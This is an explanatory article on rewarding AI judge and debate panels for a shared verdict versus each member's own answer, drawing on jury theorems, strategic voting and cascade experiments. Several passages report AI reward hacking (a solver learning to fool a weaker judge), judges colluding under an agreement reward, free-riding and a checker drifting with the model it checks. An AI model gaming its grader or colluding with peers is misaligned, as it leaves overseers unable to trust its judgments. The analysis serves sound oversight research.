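# Rewarding AI judges and debaters for the collective verdict rather than their own

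## What does it mean to reward a panel for its verdict?

AI developers often use language models to judge the work of other models. A judge model reads an answer, a summary or a diagnosis and decides whether it is correct, or which of two answers is better. Any single judge makes mistakes, so developers often use several and combine their outputs into one decision, the *verdict*. Such a group is a *panel*, whether its members act as judges, debaters or checkers.

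Anyone who trains the members of a panel can reward each one for its own answer or reward them all together when the panel's verdict is right. The choice affects how readily members follow one another, whether they gain by acting together against the panel's purpose, and how much each one checks for itself.

### Juries, debates and committees

The simplest panel is a jury. Its members judge the same item separately, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or an average, combines their answers into the verdict. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed juries as a substitute for a single large judge such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families outperformed the large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models, one each from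 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model scored every output independently, without knowing which system had produced it, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The jury mostly agreed with 300 scores from panels of human experts but was consistently stricter.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic form of debate between two models. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before a judge (a person, in the original proposal) decides who won. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to raise whatever the other left out.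 The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues hope is true but treat as an empirical question. The debaters supply arguments but do not vote, so the verdict is the judge's alone.

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee that discusses before it decides. Each member first gives a verdict and a confidence score alone. If the members disagree, they read one another's assessments and may revise their own. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, a final judge reads the whole exchange and rules. In one case, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers under review said 16 hours. One member preferred the clearer answer. Another pointed out that shirts dry side by side, so both answers were wrong and the comparison was a tie. The first member lowered its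 confidence but kept its vote, and the final judge ruled a tie. Qian and colleagues then trained one small model to write out deliberations like this by itself, so in their finished system a single model writes every member's part.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change a model's behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each thing it might write next, so it can answer the same question in many ways. During training, the model writes one or more answers to a question, and each receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI's tutorial *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains one of the simplest algorithms that do this. After many rounds, the model more often does whatever earned reward before, including things its developers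 never meant to encourage.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the typical reward as a single number for a complete answer, which doesn't show which sentence deserved it. A reward for a whole panel is even less specific, because one number covers the work of several members. The problem of working out who contributed what, so that training reinforces the right behaviour, is called *credit assignment*.

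"Pay" is shorthand here. When a member "earns" 1, the algorithm makes the behaviour that preceded the 1 more likely. The member gets nothing it can spend, and it need not want anything.

A model that is only prompted with written instructions has no reward, though an experimenter can describe one to it. For instance, the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) receive a prompt that makes winning "the primary objective" and forbids them to concede. Such a prompt may well change how a model argues, but losing the debate has no effect on the model's parameters. Described goals and trained rewards can also conflict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) put misaligned instructions into the prompts of models they were training, but the training rewards overcame those instructions and accuracy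 still rose. A finding about prompted panels is therefore weak evidence about trained ones.

### Four rewards and a grader

Before anyone can pay for a right verdict, something has to establish whether it was right. That is the job of the *grader*, which may be an answer key, a person or another model. Four basic rewards differ in what they ask the grader to check:

- Under an **own-accuracy reward**, each member earns pay when its own answer is right.
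- Under a **shared verdict reward**, every member receives the same pay, which depends on whether the panel's verdict is right.
- Under an **agreement reward**, a member earns pay when its answer matches the verdict or its peers' answers, right or wrong.
- Under a **win reward**, a debater earns pay when the judge sides with it, and its opponent loses by the same amount.

Kenton and colleagues used a win reward of the last kind. They ran the judge eight times on each debate and rewarded each side with its fraction of the votes, so a 6–2 split gave one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentive is the same because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

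The other three have a precedent in experimental economics. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) gave people private clues about the result of a random draw and had them announce their guesses one after another. In some groups, people earned money when their own guess was correct, and in others when the majority was correct. In a third arrangement, they earned more for matching the majority than for being correct. Few experiments have made this comparison with AI judges, so much of what we can say about them comes from theorems, studies of people, or language models doing other tasks.

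In practice, training often combines a reward for the verdict with other rewards. Qian and colleagues reward correct verdicts but also score the discussion that led to them. One component of their reward penalizes deliberations most heavily when they turn a correct initial majority into a wrong final verdict.

The most important detail is whether the grader checks that the panel's verdict was right or that it was accepted. When the grader is a reliable answer key, the accepted verdicts are the right ones. Most tasks for which developers want AI judges have no such key, and a model's approval takes its place.

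Kenton and colleagues measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from correctness, using mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They trained a model to write solutions and rewarded it when a weaker judge model, which could itself solve only about two thirds of the problems, accepted them. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's decisions corresponded less and less to the truth. When the same model was rewarded according to the answer key, its accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The experiment tested a single model facing a judge, not a panel sharing a reward. Still, sharing a reward does not fix a grader that members can fool, and a panel graded by another model is exposed to the same problem.

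A panel can also be the grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method in which several judges together supply the reward for training another model. That model then learns to repeat the panel's mistakes, and training the panel itself would require a second grader.

### Three judges and what they earn

Suppose three judges vote on whether a solution is correct, and the majority decides the verdict. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. It is wrong when only one judge is right (18.9%) or none are (2.7%).

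The table shows each judge's reward, 1 or 0, in the two cases where the judges disagree. In this table, the agreement reward gives a judge 1 for matching the verdict.

| Case | Judge | Own-accuracy reward | Shared verdict reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong: the verdict is right | Each right judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | The wrong judge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong: the verdict is wrong | The right judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
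| | Each wrong judge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When two of the three judges are right, the own-accuracy and agreement rewards are identical. When two are wrong, the agreement reward goes to those two and not to the one that got the answer right. The first case is more than twice as common as the second, so an agreement reward can look like an accuracy reward most of the time. The difference isn't apparent from average rewards either. Honest judges average 0.70 per question under the own-accuracy reward, 0.784 under the shared reward and 0.79 under the agreement reward. The agreement reward is also tempting because it can be computed without an answer key.

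The shared verdict reward treats every panel member the same on any one question, so a judge that erred gets as much as the judges that corrected for it. Over many questions, the reward does reflect a judge's own accuracy, but only weakly. A judge is rewarded 91% of the time when its own answer is right and 49% of the time when it is wrong, whereas an own-accuracy reward would give 100% and 0%. One way to strengthen that signal is a *marginal-contribution reward*, which rewards each member for how much its participation improved the verdict.

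### Condorcet's theorem

The calculation above is an instance of a result that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and every voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking it. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the probability of a correct majority rises with each larger odd-sized group and approaches certainty. With judges who are each right 70% of the time, a panel of five is right 83.7% of the time and a panel of nine 90.1%. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel does worse.

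Two assumptions matter for rewards. The first is independence, which means that learning one judge was right must not make it more likely that another was. Secret ballots do not guarantee this, because voters who share evidence or background tend to err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Committees deliberately give up some independence, hoping that discussion will make each member right more often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, deliberation usually has this effect, with exceptions where misleading evidence spreads.

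The second assumption, sincere voting, is easier to miss because the voters in Condorcet's theorem have no motives, only a probability of being right. In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of honest voter. An informative voter follows its *private signal*, the evidence it found before seeing what others say. A sincere voter votes as if it were the only one deciding. In the three-judge example, both would vote the same way if the two answers were equally likely at the start, because a judge with evidence that is right 70% of the time, and nothing else to go on, should follow it. They can vote differently when a voter begins so sure of one answer that contrary evidence would not change its mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even voters who all want a correct decision can have reason to vote insincerely, against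 what they believe.

### Deference, collusion and free-riding

*Deference* means giving another member's answer instead of the one suggested by one's own evidence. It can be sensible. If two honest judges have announced the opposite of what a third judge's evidence suggests, switching to their answer raises the third judge's chance of being right from 30% to 70% and leaves the verdict unchanged. But the panel becomes less accurate when members defer too early. If the second and third judges both copy the first, the majority is right 70% of the time instead of 78.4%.

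*Collusion* means members acting together to raise their reward at the expense of the panel's purpose. Three judges under an agreement reward could answer "correct" to everything, whatever they read, and each would receive 1 per question instead of 0.79. They would not need to exchange messages, since training reinforces matching answers however they arise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, describes a related danger when a model and the model that checks it come from the same family. The two can drift together until the checker's reward carries no information.

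*Free-riding* means skipping the work of checking while still being rewarded for the work of others. Zhang lists it among the main risks of rewarding a whole team for a shared outcome, though for teams of language models in general and not for judges in particular. In the three-judge example, a judge can't change the verdict when the other two agree, which happens 58% of the time. If it tosses a coin instead of reading the solutions, it still receives the shared reward on 70% of questions, 8.4 percentage points less than if it did the work.

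## If every judge wants the right verdict, will each vote on its own evidence?

Under a shared verdict reward, every judge earns more when the panel is right, but this does not guarantee that each will vote on its own evidence. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) modeled voters who all want the better of two alternatives and who each have some private evidence about which one that is. They showed that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

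Laziness plays no part in this, because the voters get their evidence for free. The difficulty comes from the vote itself.

### Only a pivotal vote counts

A judge's vote affects a shared reward only when it changes the verdict. A rational judge can therefore ignore every case that the other votes settle and consider what would be true if its own vote were pivotal. Being pivotal would itself be informative, because it depends on how the others voted, and their votes depend on what they saw.

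Often the extra information doesn't change how a judge should vote. The three judges from before have private signals that are right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Under majority rule, a judge is pivotal only when the other two split. If those two voted honestly, meaning according to their signals, then their signals favored different answers and cancel out, so the judge should follow its own. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium here, and the panel is right 78.4% of the time.

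Now change only the rule. The judges are checking work, half of which is unsafe, and the panel flags a piece as "unsafe" only if all three vote that way. A developer might choose such a rule to avoid false alarms. A judge that saw "safe" is now pivotal only when the other two have both voted "unsafe". If they voted honestly, two of the three signals point to "unsafe" and one to "safe", so the chance that the work is unsafe is

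0.3 × 0.7² / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%.

The judge should vote "unsafe", against its own evidence. In all other cases its vote makes no difference, so voting this way costs nothing.

A trained judge could end up doing this without any reasoning about pivotal votes. Suppose the other two judges vote honestly and the third sees "safe". Switching its vote to "unsafe" corrects the verdict on 14.7% of these questions, spoils it on 6.3% and has no effect on the rest, so training on the shared reward would, on average, push the judge towards switching. An own-accuracy reward would push it towards voting "safe", which would earn 1 on 70% of these questions, compared with 30% for voting "unsafe". This is a deduction from the rewards, not an experimental finding.

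### What unanimity does to three judges

If one judge always votes "unsafe" and the other two vote honestly, the panel's accuracy rises from 65.8% to 70%. But each of the three judges has the same reason to switch. If all three always voted "unsafe", the panel would flag everything and be right only half the time.

To find an equilibrium in which all three behave alike, let *s* be the probability that a judge votes "unsafe" after seeing "safe". A judge that sees "unsafe" always votes accordingly. Each judge then votes "unsafe" with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* when the work is unsafe, and 0.3 + 0.7*s* when it is safe. A judge that saw "safe" will randomize only if its two possible votes are equally good when it is pivotal, which requires

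0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)².

The left side is the probability that, when the work is unsafe, a judge sees "safe" while the other two vote "unsafe". The right side is the same probability when the work is safe. Taking square roots and solving gives *s* ≈ 0.314, so a judge who sees "safe" votes "unsafe" about 31% of the time.

The panel now flags 50.1% of unsafe work, up from 34.3% under honest voting, but it also flags 14.1% of safe work, up from 2.7%. Overall accuracy rises only from 65.8% to 68.0%, and the panel loses most of the protection against false alarms that is the reason to require unanimity. Honest judges deciding by simple majority would still do much better.

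*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses this problem for criminal juries. It shows that when jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The table repeats the calculation above for larger panels. A false alarm is safe work that the panel flags.

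| Judges | False alarms, honest votes, unanimity | False alarms, strategic votes, unanimity | Accuracy, honest votes, unanimity | Accuracy, strategic votes, unanimity | Accuracy, honest votes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 65.8% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 90.1% |

If flagging work requires a unanimous vote, nine honest judges, who each vote on their own evidence, almost never raise a false alarm, but only because they flag almost nothing. They catch 4% of unsafe work. Strategic judges compensate by voting "unsafe" 77% of the time when their own signal is "safe". As the strategic panel grows further, its false-alarm rate approaches 22.7%.

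These numbers depend on evidence that is never better than 70% reliable. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, studied voters whose evidence varies in strength. When an "unsafe" verdict requires unanimity, a very large panel can get every case right only if some judges occasionally find arbitrarily strong evidence of safety. A checker that can sometimes prove a piece of work safe would meet that condition, unlike one that only forms impressions.

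Strategic votes are also hard to reuse under a different voting rule. In the three-judge equilibrium, each judge's own vote is right only 63.7% of the time, although its evidence is as good as before. If a developer trained the judges to this point and then switched to majority rule, the panel would be right 68.0% of the time, exactly as often as under unanimity. To recover the 78.4%, the judges would have to learn to vote honestly again. Judges rewarded for their own accuracy would not need this retraining, since their votes don't depend on how the panel combines them.

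### Majority rule is not always safe

Majority rule worked above because the judges were as likely to miss a problem as to imagine one. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the signals are lopsided. In a vote on pandemic restrictions, voters receive a warning 90% of the time when the risk is high, but also 60% of the time when it is low.

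Suppose three AI judges are this prone to false alarms, and half the work is unsafe. A judge that sees a warning and decides alone should say "unsafe", because the chance that the work is unsafe is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. But under majority rule, its vote matters only when one of the other judges saw a warning and the other did not. The missing warning is stronger evidence than the other judge's warning, because it is four times as common with safe work as with unsafe work. When the others split this way, the chance that the work is unsafe falls to 36%, and the judge should vote "safe".

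This panel is right 66.2% of the time when all three judges vote honestly. If one judge always votes "safe" and the other two stay honest, accuracy rises to 72.5%, and no judge can improve on that by changing its strategy alone. If the panel instead requires unanimity, flagging work only when all three judges see a warning, it is right about 76% of the time, and honest voting is an equilibrium.

So neither rule is best in general. Judges with a shared reward have reason to vote honestly when the rule makes good use of honest votes, and to compensate for the rule when it doesn't. A developer who doesn't know which way the judges tend to err can't easily tell which they will do.

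### The best joint strategy is an equilibrium

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that strategic voting need not undermine Condorcet's theorem, although the results so far may suggest that it does. The argument is short and concerns games in which all players have the same payoff.

Under a shared verdict reward, every judge's expected reward is the probability that the verdict is right. A combination of strategies that makes this probability as high as possible is an equilibrium, because no judge can raise it further by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting, since honest voting is one of the available combinations. So whenever the accuracy of honest voting approaches 100% as the panel grows, the accuracy of some equilibrium does too.

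The unanimity example fits this argument. The three judges can reach at most 70%, which they do when one of them always votes "unsafe" and leaves the verdict to the other two. This is an equilibrium, but it requires the judges to have different roles. If all three must use the same strategy, the 31% solution is the best they can do. This may matter for panels of copies of one model with identical prompts, because the copies have no way to know which of them should take which role.

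McLennan's argument takes the voting rule as given, and a bad rule limits even the best equilibrium. The argument also doesn't show that the judges will find that equilibrium, since there can be others. For example, all three judges might vote "safe" whatever they see. This is also an equilibrium, because no judge can change the verdict alone under either unanimity or majority rule, but the panel is right only half the time. Training could get stuck here, because a judge that tries "unsafe" while the others vote "safe" gets the same reward as before, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The reward would change only if two judges tried "unsafe" on the same question under majority rule, or all three under unanimity.

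If the three judges switched to honest voting together, all of them would earn more, so judges who can coordinate can escape the bad equilibrium. Under other rewards, the same ability makes collusion possible. In the 2023 paper that distinguished informative from sincere voters, Han and colleagues considered equilibria that no *group* of voters can improve on by more than a small amount. They proved that in a large enough electorate, all such equilibria almost always lead to the decision that most voters would choose if they knew the truth. For judges with a shared verdict reward, that decision is the right verdict. The theorem concerns very large electorates, though, so we can infer little from it about a panel of three.

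Coordination is more dangerous when voters want opposite outcomes. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) studied a majority and a minority with opposed preferences. They found exactly how large a coordinating group must be to upset a good outcome, a threshold that depends on the size of the majority and the quality of the evidence. If only groups smaller than this can coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which a large electorate almost always reaches the majority's preferred decision. The threshold stays above zero even when the majority is only slightly larger than the minority. A shared reward is supposed to prevent such a split, but a panel might still contain judges whose earlier training taught them to favour wrong verdicts.

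### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that judges err independently, but AI judges often don't. Peleg and Zamir's *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (2010) allows any kind of dependence between voters. It starts from McLennan's result that if some way of voting makes the probability of a correct verdict approach 1 as the jury grows, then some equilibrium does too.

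They gave a complete answer for voters who are statistically interchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference which voter is which. One can then think of each question as having its own difficulty, which sets the probability that any one voter is right. Given that probability, the voters err independently. A growing jury approaches certainty only if this probability is above one half not just on average but on every question, apart from a set of questions that practically never come up.

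Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary and each judge gets them right 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets them right only 30% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time on average. But a very large panel gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. Kohli's nine AI judges, worth about two independent votes, may have had this kind of problem.

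Voters can correct such errors by voting strategically, but only if they know whose evidence is bad. In one of Peleg and Zamir's examples, every voter's signal is right less than half the time, and the jury becomes almost certain to reach the right verdict if everyone votes against their signal. In another, more than half the voters always receive the wrong signal. If those voters toss coins instead, their votes roughly cancel out and the well-informed minority decides the verdict. In the mixed example above, a judge that can't tell a misleading question from an ordinary one has no reason to vote against its evidence.

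### Talking before the vote

Under unanimity, the judge whose evidence pointed to "safe" voted against that evidence because its vote could decide the verdict only when the other two had both voted "unsafe". Discussion changes the cases in which a judge's vote can decide the verdict.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds communication to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Jurors first vote in a non-binding straw poll, see the totals, and then cast the votes that count. Suppose the three judges report their signals honestly in the poll and then all vote for whichever answer received more reports. If a judge that saw "safe" reported "unsafe" instead, the lie would affect the verdict only if the other two reports were split. In that case its own signal is the best guide available, so lying would lower the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 30%.

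The judge has no reason to vote against the poll's majority in the final vote either. If the poll shows two reports of "unsafe" and one of "safe", there is a 70% chance that the work is unsafe, so even the judge that saw "safe" votes "unsafe". This deference loses no information, because the judge has already reported its evidence. The final vote is always unanimous, and the panel is right 78.4% of the time even under the unanimity rule.

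*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) shows that if jurors can communicate in any way they like before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The jurors can settle on a verdict during the discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so no juror gains by voting differently, whether the rule requires 6 votes out of 10 or 9. Unanimity allows fewer outcomes, because one juror can block a verdict that the others have agreed on. This need not be a problem for a panel with a shared reward, because its members have no reason to block the verdict that best fits their combined evidence.

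Juries can still reach bad outcomes after discussion. In *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is*, an earlier version of the paper, Gerardi and Yariv (2002) pointed out that always convicting, whatever the evidence, can be an equilibrium under any voting rule short of unanimity, even if one juror would always rather acquit. They also found that when evidence is costly, members of a large group are tempted to leave gathering it to others.

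Honest discussion depends on the jurors wanting the same thing. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe a jury in which two cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while the third wants to convict if at least one does. Suppose the rule is unanimity and the third juror sees a sign of innocence. That juror's report matters only if both cautious jurors have seen signs of guilt. In that case the third juror wants to convict, so it does better to report guilt. When jurors know that their standards differ in this way, no voting rule can guarantee that they all tell the truth.

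Jurors can be more honest when they don't know one another's standards for convicting. Under majority rule, a juror that lies to get a conviction might persuade two cautious colleagues, as it intended. But if the colleagues are like-minded, the lie might lead them to convict someone whom none of them would convict if they knew the facts. Austen-Smith and Feddersen derive a condition under which the risk of this mistake is large enough to keep everyone honest. With signals that are 70% accurate, the condition holds for both types of juror when each colleague has between a 43% and a 57% chance of being cautious. It never holds under unanimity, because a juror whose lie backfires can always vote to acquit. The theory therefore gives a reason not to make jurors declare their leanings before a discussion.

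A shared verdict reward removes the conflict of standards if training has overridden the models' earlier leanings, but it does not ensure that the judges begin with the same beliefs. *Committee decisions*, a theoretical paper on straw votes, gives an example in which members with extreme initial beliefs may have reason to hide their evidence. An AI judge that starts out convinced that nearly all the work it sees is unsafe might likewise misreport a "safe" signal because it expects the other judges to take the signal too seriously, even though they all want the same verdict.

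Gerardi and Yariv cite an experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) in which people went through Coughlan's procedure. The participants tended to reveal their evidence in the straw poll, but less fully than the model predicts.

In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues proved that in many situations a single majority vote has no equilibrium in which nobody randomizes and voters with the same preferences behave alike. Adding a poll before the vote creates one for large electorates. In it, members whose preference depends on the facts follow their signals in the poll, then vote for whichever alternative looks better given the totals. The researchers also ran the procedure with language models simulating the voters. When the signals were lopsided, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) reached the right decision more often with the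 poll than without it. Some changed their votes after seeing the totals. The models weren't trained on the outcome of the vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared verdict reward would make this behavior more or less common.

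## Does a shared reward make members copy each other more or less?

When panel members answer in turn, later members can see earlier answers and may copy them. Their reward affects whether they should. In experiments with people, paying for a correct group decision reduced copying, but people still copied often when they were paid for agreeing with the group.

### How a cascade begins

An *information cascade* begins when earlier answers are strong enough evidence that the next member should follow them whatever its own evidence suggests. From then on, members learn nothing new from each additional answer.

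In a simple example, judges answer in turn, and each is rewarded for its own accuracy. Half the work they check is unsafe, and each judge's private signal is right 70% of the time. The first judge follows its signal. The second does too, even if its signal contradicts the first answer, because we assume that judges break ties by following their own signals. If the first two both say "safe", a third judge that sees "unsafe" should still say "safe", because it has two signals against one. In that case, the third judge says "safe" whatever its signal, so its answer gives the fourth judge no new evidence. The fourth judge therefore faces the same choice as the third, and so does every judge after it.

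If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third judge starts afresh. Each pair is therefore both right (0.7² = 49%), both wrong (0.3² = 9%) or split (42%), and the first pair to agree starts the cascade. The probability that it starts in the right direction is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%.

With five judges, the majority is right if the first two are both right (49%), if they split and the next two are both right (0.42 × 0.49 = 20.6%), or if both pairs split and the fifth judge is right (0.42² × 0.7 = 12.3%). The majority is therefore right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% when judges answer separately.

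| Judges | Majority right, answering in turn | Majority right, answering separately |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Very many | 84.5% | approaches 100% |

A panel of three judges loses no accuracy by answering in turn, because two matching answers already settle the vote. Larger panels do lose accuracy, and the loss grows with their size. Adding judges beyond about nine brings almost no benefit.

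Each judge still does better for itself by copying. In the five-judge panel, copying raises the average judge's accuracy from 70% to 75.7%, even though the majority is right less often. Mann (2022) found the same trade-off in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, using a model where evidence varies in strength, so a member with unusually strong evidence can break a run of matching answers. When members of groups of 25 were rewarded for their own accuracy, the most common result was that everyone chose correctly, but the distribution of results had a second peak where everyone chose wrongly. Mann also showed that members would choose independently again if an answer earned less the more members had already given it.

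### What it pays to disagree

Suppose the first two of five judges have said "safe", the third has seen "unsafe", and the last two will answer according to their own signals. If the third judge copies the first two, the verdict is "safe" and is right 70% of the time. If it says "unsafe", the verdict changes only when both remaining judges say "unsafe". In that case three of the five signals point to "unsafe", so the changed verdict is right 70% of the time. Overall, disagreeing raises the chance of a right verdict from 70% to 78.4%.

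The table shows the third judge's chance of earning its reward. As before, the agreement reward goes to judges who match the verdict.

| Reward | If it copies the first two | If it reports its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own-accuracy reward | 70% | 30% |
| Shared verdict reward | 70% | 78.4% |
| Agreement reward | 100% | 21% |

A third judge is in this position on 21% of questions. These questions account for the whole difference between 81.9% and 83.7%, because copying can't change the five-judge verdict on any of the others.

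Mixing the first two rewards might not help. If the third judge reports its evidence, it loses 40 percentage points under the own-accuracy reward and gains 8.4 under the shared one. If a developer combines the two in a weighted average, reporting benefits the judge only when the shared reward has more than about 83% of the weight.

The advantage also depends on what the last two judges do. If they would copy the first two however the third judge votes, the third judge can't change the verdict and earns its reward 70% of the time either way. Ali and Kartik proved that such herding can be an equilibrium even when members care about the group's decision as well as their own. A panel in training could therefore get stuck copying, because a judge that tries honest disagreement earns nothing extra while the later judges keep copying. The lone judge that tries "unsafe" in a panel that always votes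 "safe" has the same problem.

*Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), a blog post, proposes rewarding everyone for the last member's answer alone. The earlier members should then ignore one another and report their own evidence, and the last member should go with the majority of those reports and its own evidence. Five judges would be right 83.7% of the time, the same as if they had voted separately. Some AI committees already suit this scheme because a final judge reads the other members' assessments before ruling.

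### Three ways to pay the same group

Hung and Plott's experiment used rewards much like the three in the table. People with private clues announced their guesses one at a time in random order, and each knew every earlier guess but none of the earlier participants' clues.

*Chapter Three, Part V* (2010), an online account of the experiment, describes the clues as marbles drawn from one of two urns. One urn held twice as many light marbles as dark ones, and the other held twice as many dark as light. A single marble therefore indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. With clues this accurate, a cascade that follows the rules above settles on the right urn 80% of the time.

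*Chapter Three, Part V* reports that cascades started in 78% of trials when participants earned money for their own correct answers. When Hung and Plott instead paid people according to whether the majority was right, participants relied more on their own marbles and cascades became much rarer. Each participant was more likely to be wrong as a result, but the chapter reports that the groups' decisions became significantly more accurate. Under a third rule, which rewarded matching the majority, there were again substantial numbers of cascades.

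The second and third rules both tied pay to the majority, but only the second reduced copying. The effect therefore depends on whether the group has to be right for its members to be paid. A shared verdict reward for an AI panel has this requirement, unlike an agreement reward.

People copy others less readily than theory predicts, even when they earn money only for their own answers. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) describes the economist Georg Weizsäcker's analysis of 13 earlier cascade experiments. Participants mostly followed their own evidence when that paid better, but they were reluctant to follow others unless doing so paid much better.

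March and Ziegelmeyer suspected that some of this reluctance was meant to help the people who guessed later. They had two groups of participants guess in parallel and made only one group's guesses public. Each participant earned a euro for their own correct guess, so nobody gained money by informing others. Even so, participants whose guesses were public contradicted their own evidence less often than the others. This difference appeared when the incentive to follow was moderately weak, but not when it was strong. In a second experiment, participants learned after each game which clues the public guesses had been based on, and the effect was larger.

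A shared verdict reward gives people a selfish reason not to copy each other. Some people are already inclined not to, which may have made it easier for the participants in Hung and Plott's experiment to stop copying. AI judges may not share that inclination, and experiments on conformity in language models offer evidence about whether they do.

### Estimates instead of votes

Many AI panels average scores instead of counting votes. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest experiment to this with people. In the experiment, 141 people in 23 groups answered 16 questions about places in London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. Each participant answered by moving a dot on a map, saw the map again, and then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, a star on the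 second map showed the average position of the group's first answers.

Participants received a basic payment and could earn entries in a prize draw. Under individual pay, they earned an entry when their own final answer was in the correct square of the map. Under collective pay, everyone earned one when the group's average was accurate. The shared reward was reliably graded, but a chance in a prize draw is a fairly weak incentive.

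Under individual pay, seeing the star moved people's final answers closer to the group's average. The researchers estimated a 99.88% probability that it reduced diversity and a 99.57% probability that it made the group's average less accurate. Under collective pay, they found little evidence that the star had any effect. The probabilities were 73.35% for diversity and 69.13% for accuracy, where 50% would mean that the data favored neither direction.

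These percentages show how confident we can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. They also come from separate tests of each kind of pay, so strong evidence under one and weak evidence under the other doesn't establish that the two differ. The overall comparisons between individual and collective pay were inconclusive (76.25% for diversity and 65.35% for accuracy). The experiment supports Hung and Plott's result but would be weak evidence on its own.

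The loss of accuracy is also harder to explain here than in a vote. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average doesn't change. Copying could therefore have reduced accuracy only if it was uneven, for instance if people with good first answers moved a larger fraction of the way than people with bad ones.

Averages have another weakness, even when nobody sees anyone else's answer. Suppose five forecasters are estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. All five see the same 10 flips, and each sees 10 more in private. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should give both sets equal weight. But if all five do this, the shared flips get half the weight in the average, although they are only 10 of the 60 flips the group has seen. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, showed that paying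 forecasters for the accuracy of the average instead can correct this. In equilibrium, each gives its private flips five sixths of the weight and the shared flips one sixth, so the average counts all 60 flips equally.

Peker tested this kind of reasoning on 321 students in the United States, who predicted the number of heads in 100 coin flips. Each participant saw 10 shared flips and 10 private ones. Some could earn up to £3 for the accuracy of their own forecast, and others could earn up to £3 for the accuracy of their group's average. The groups had 5, 10 or 30 members, and every member except the participant was a computer program that repeated the shared evidence.

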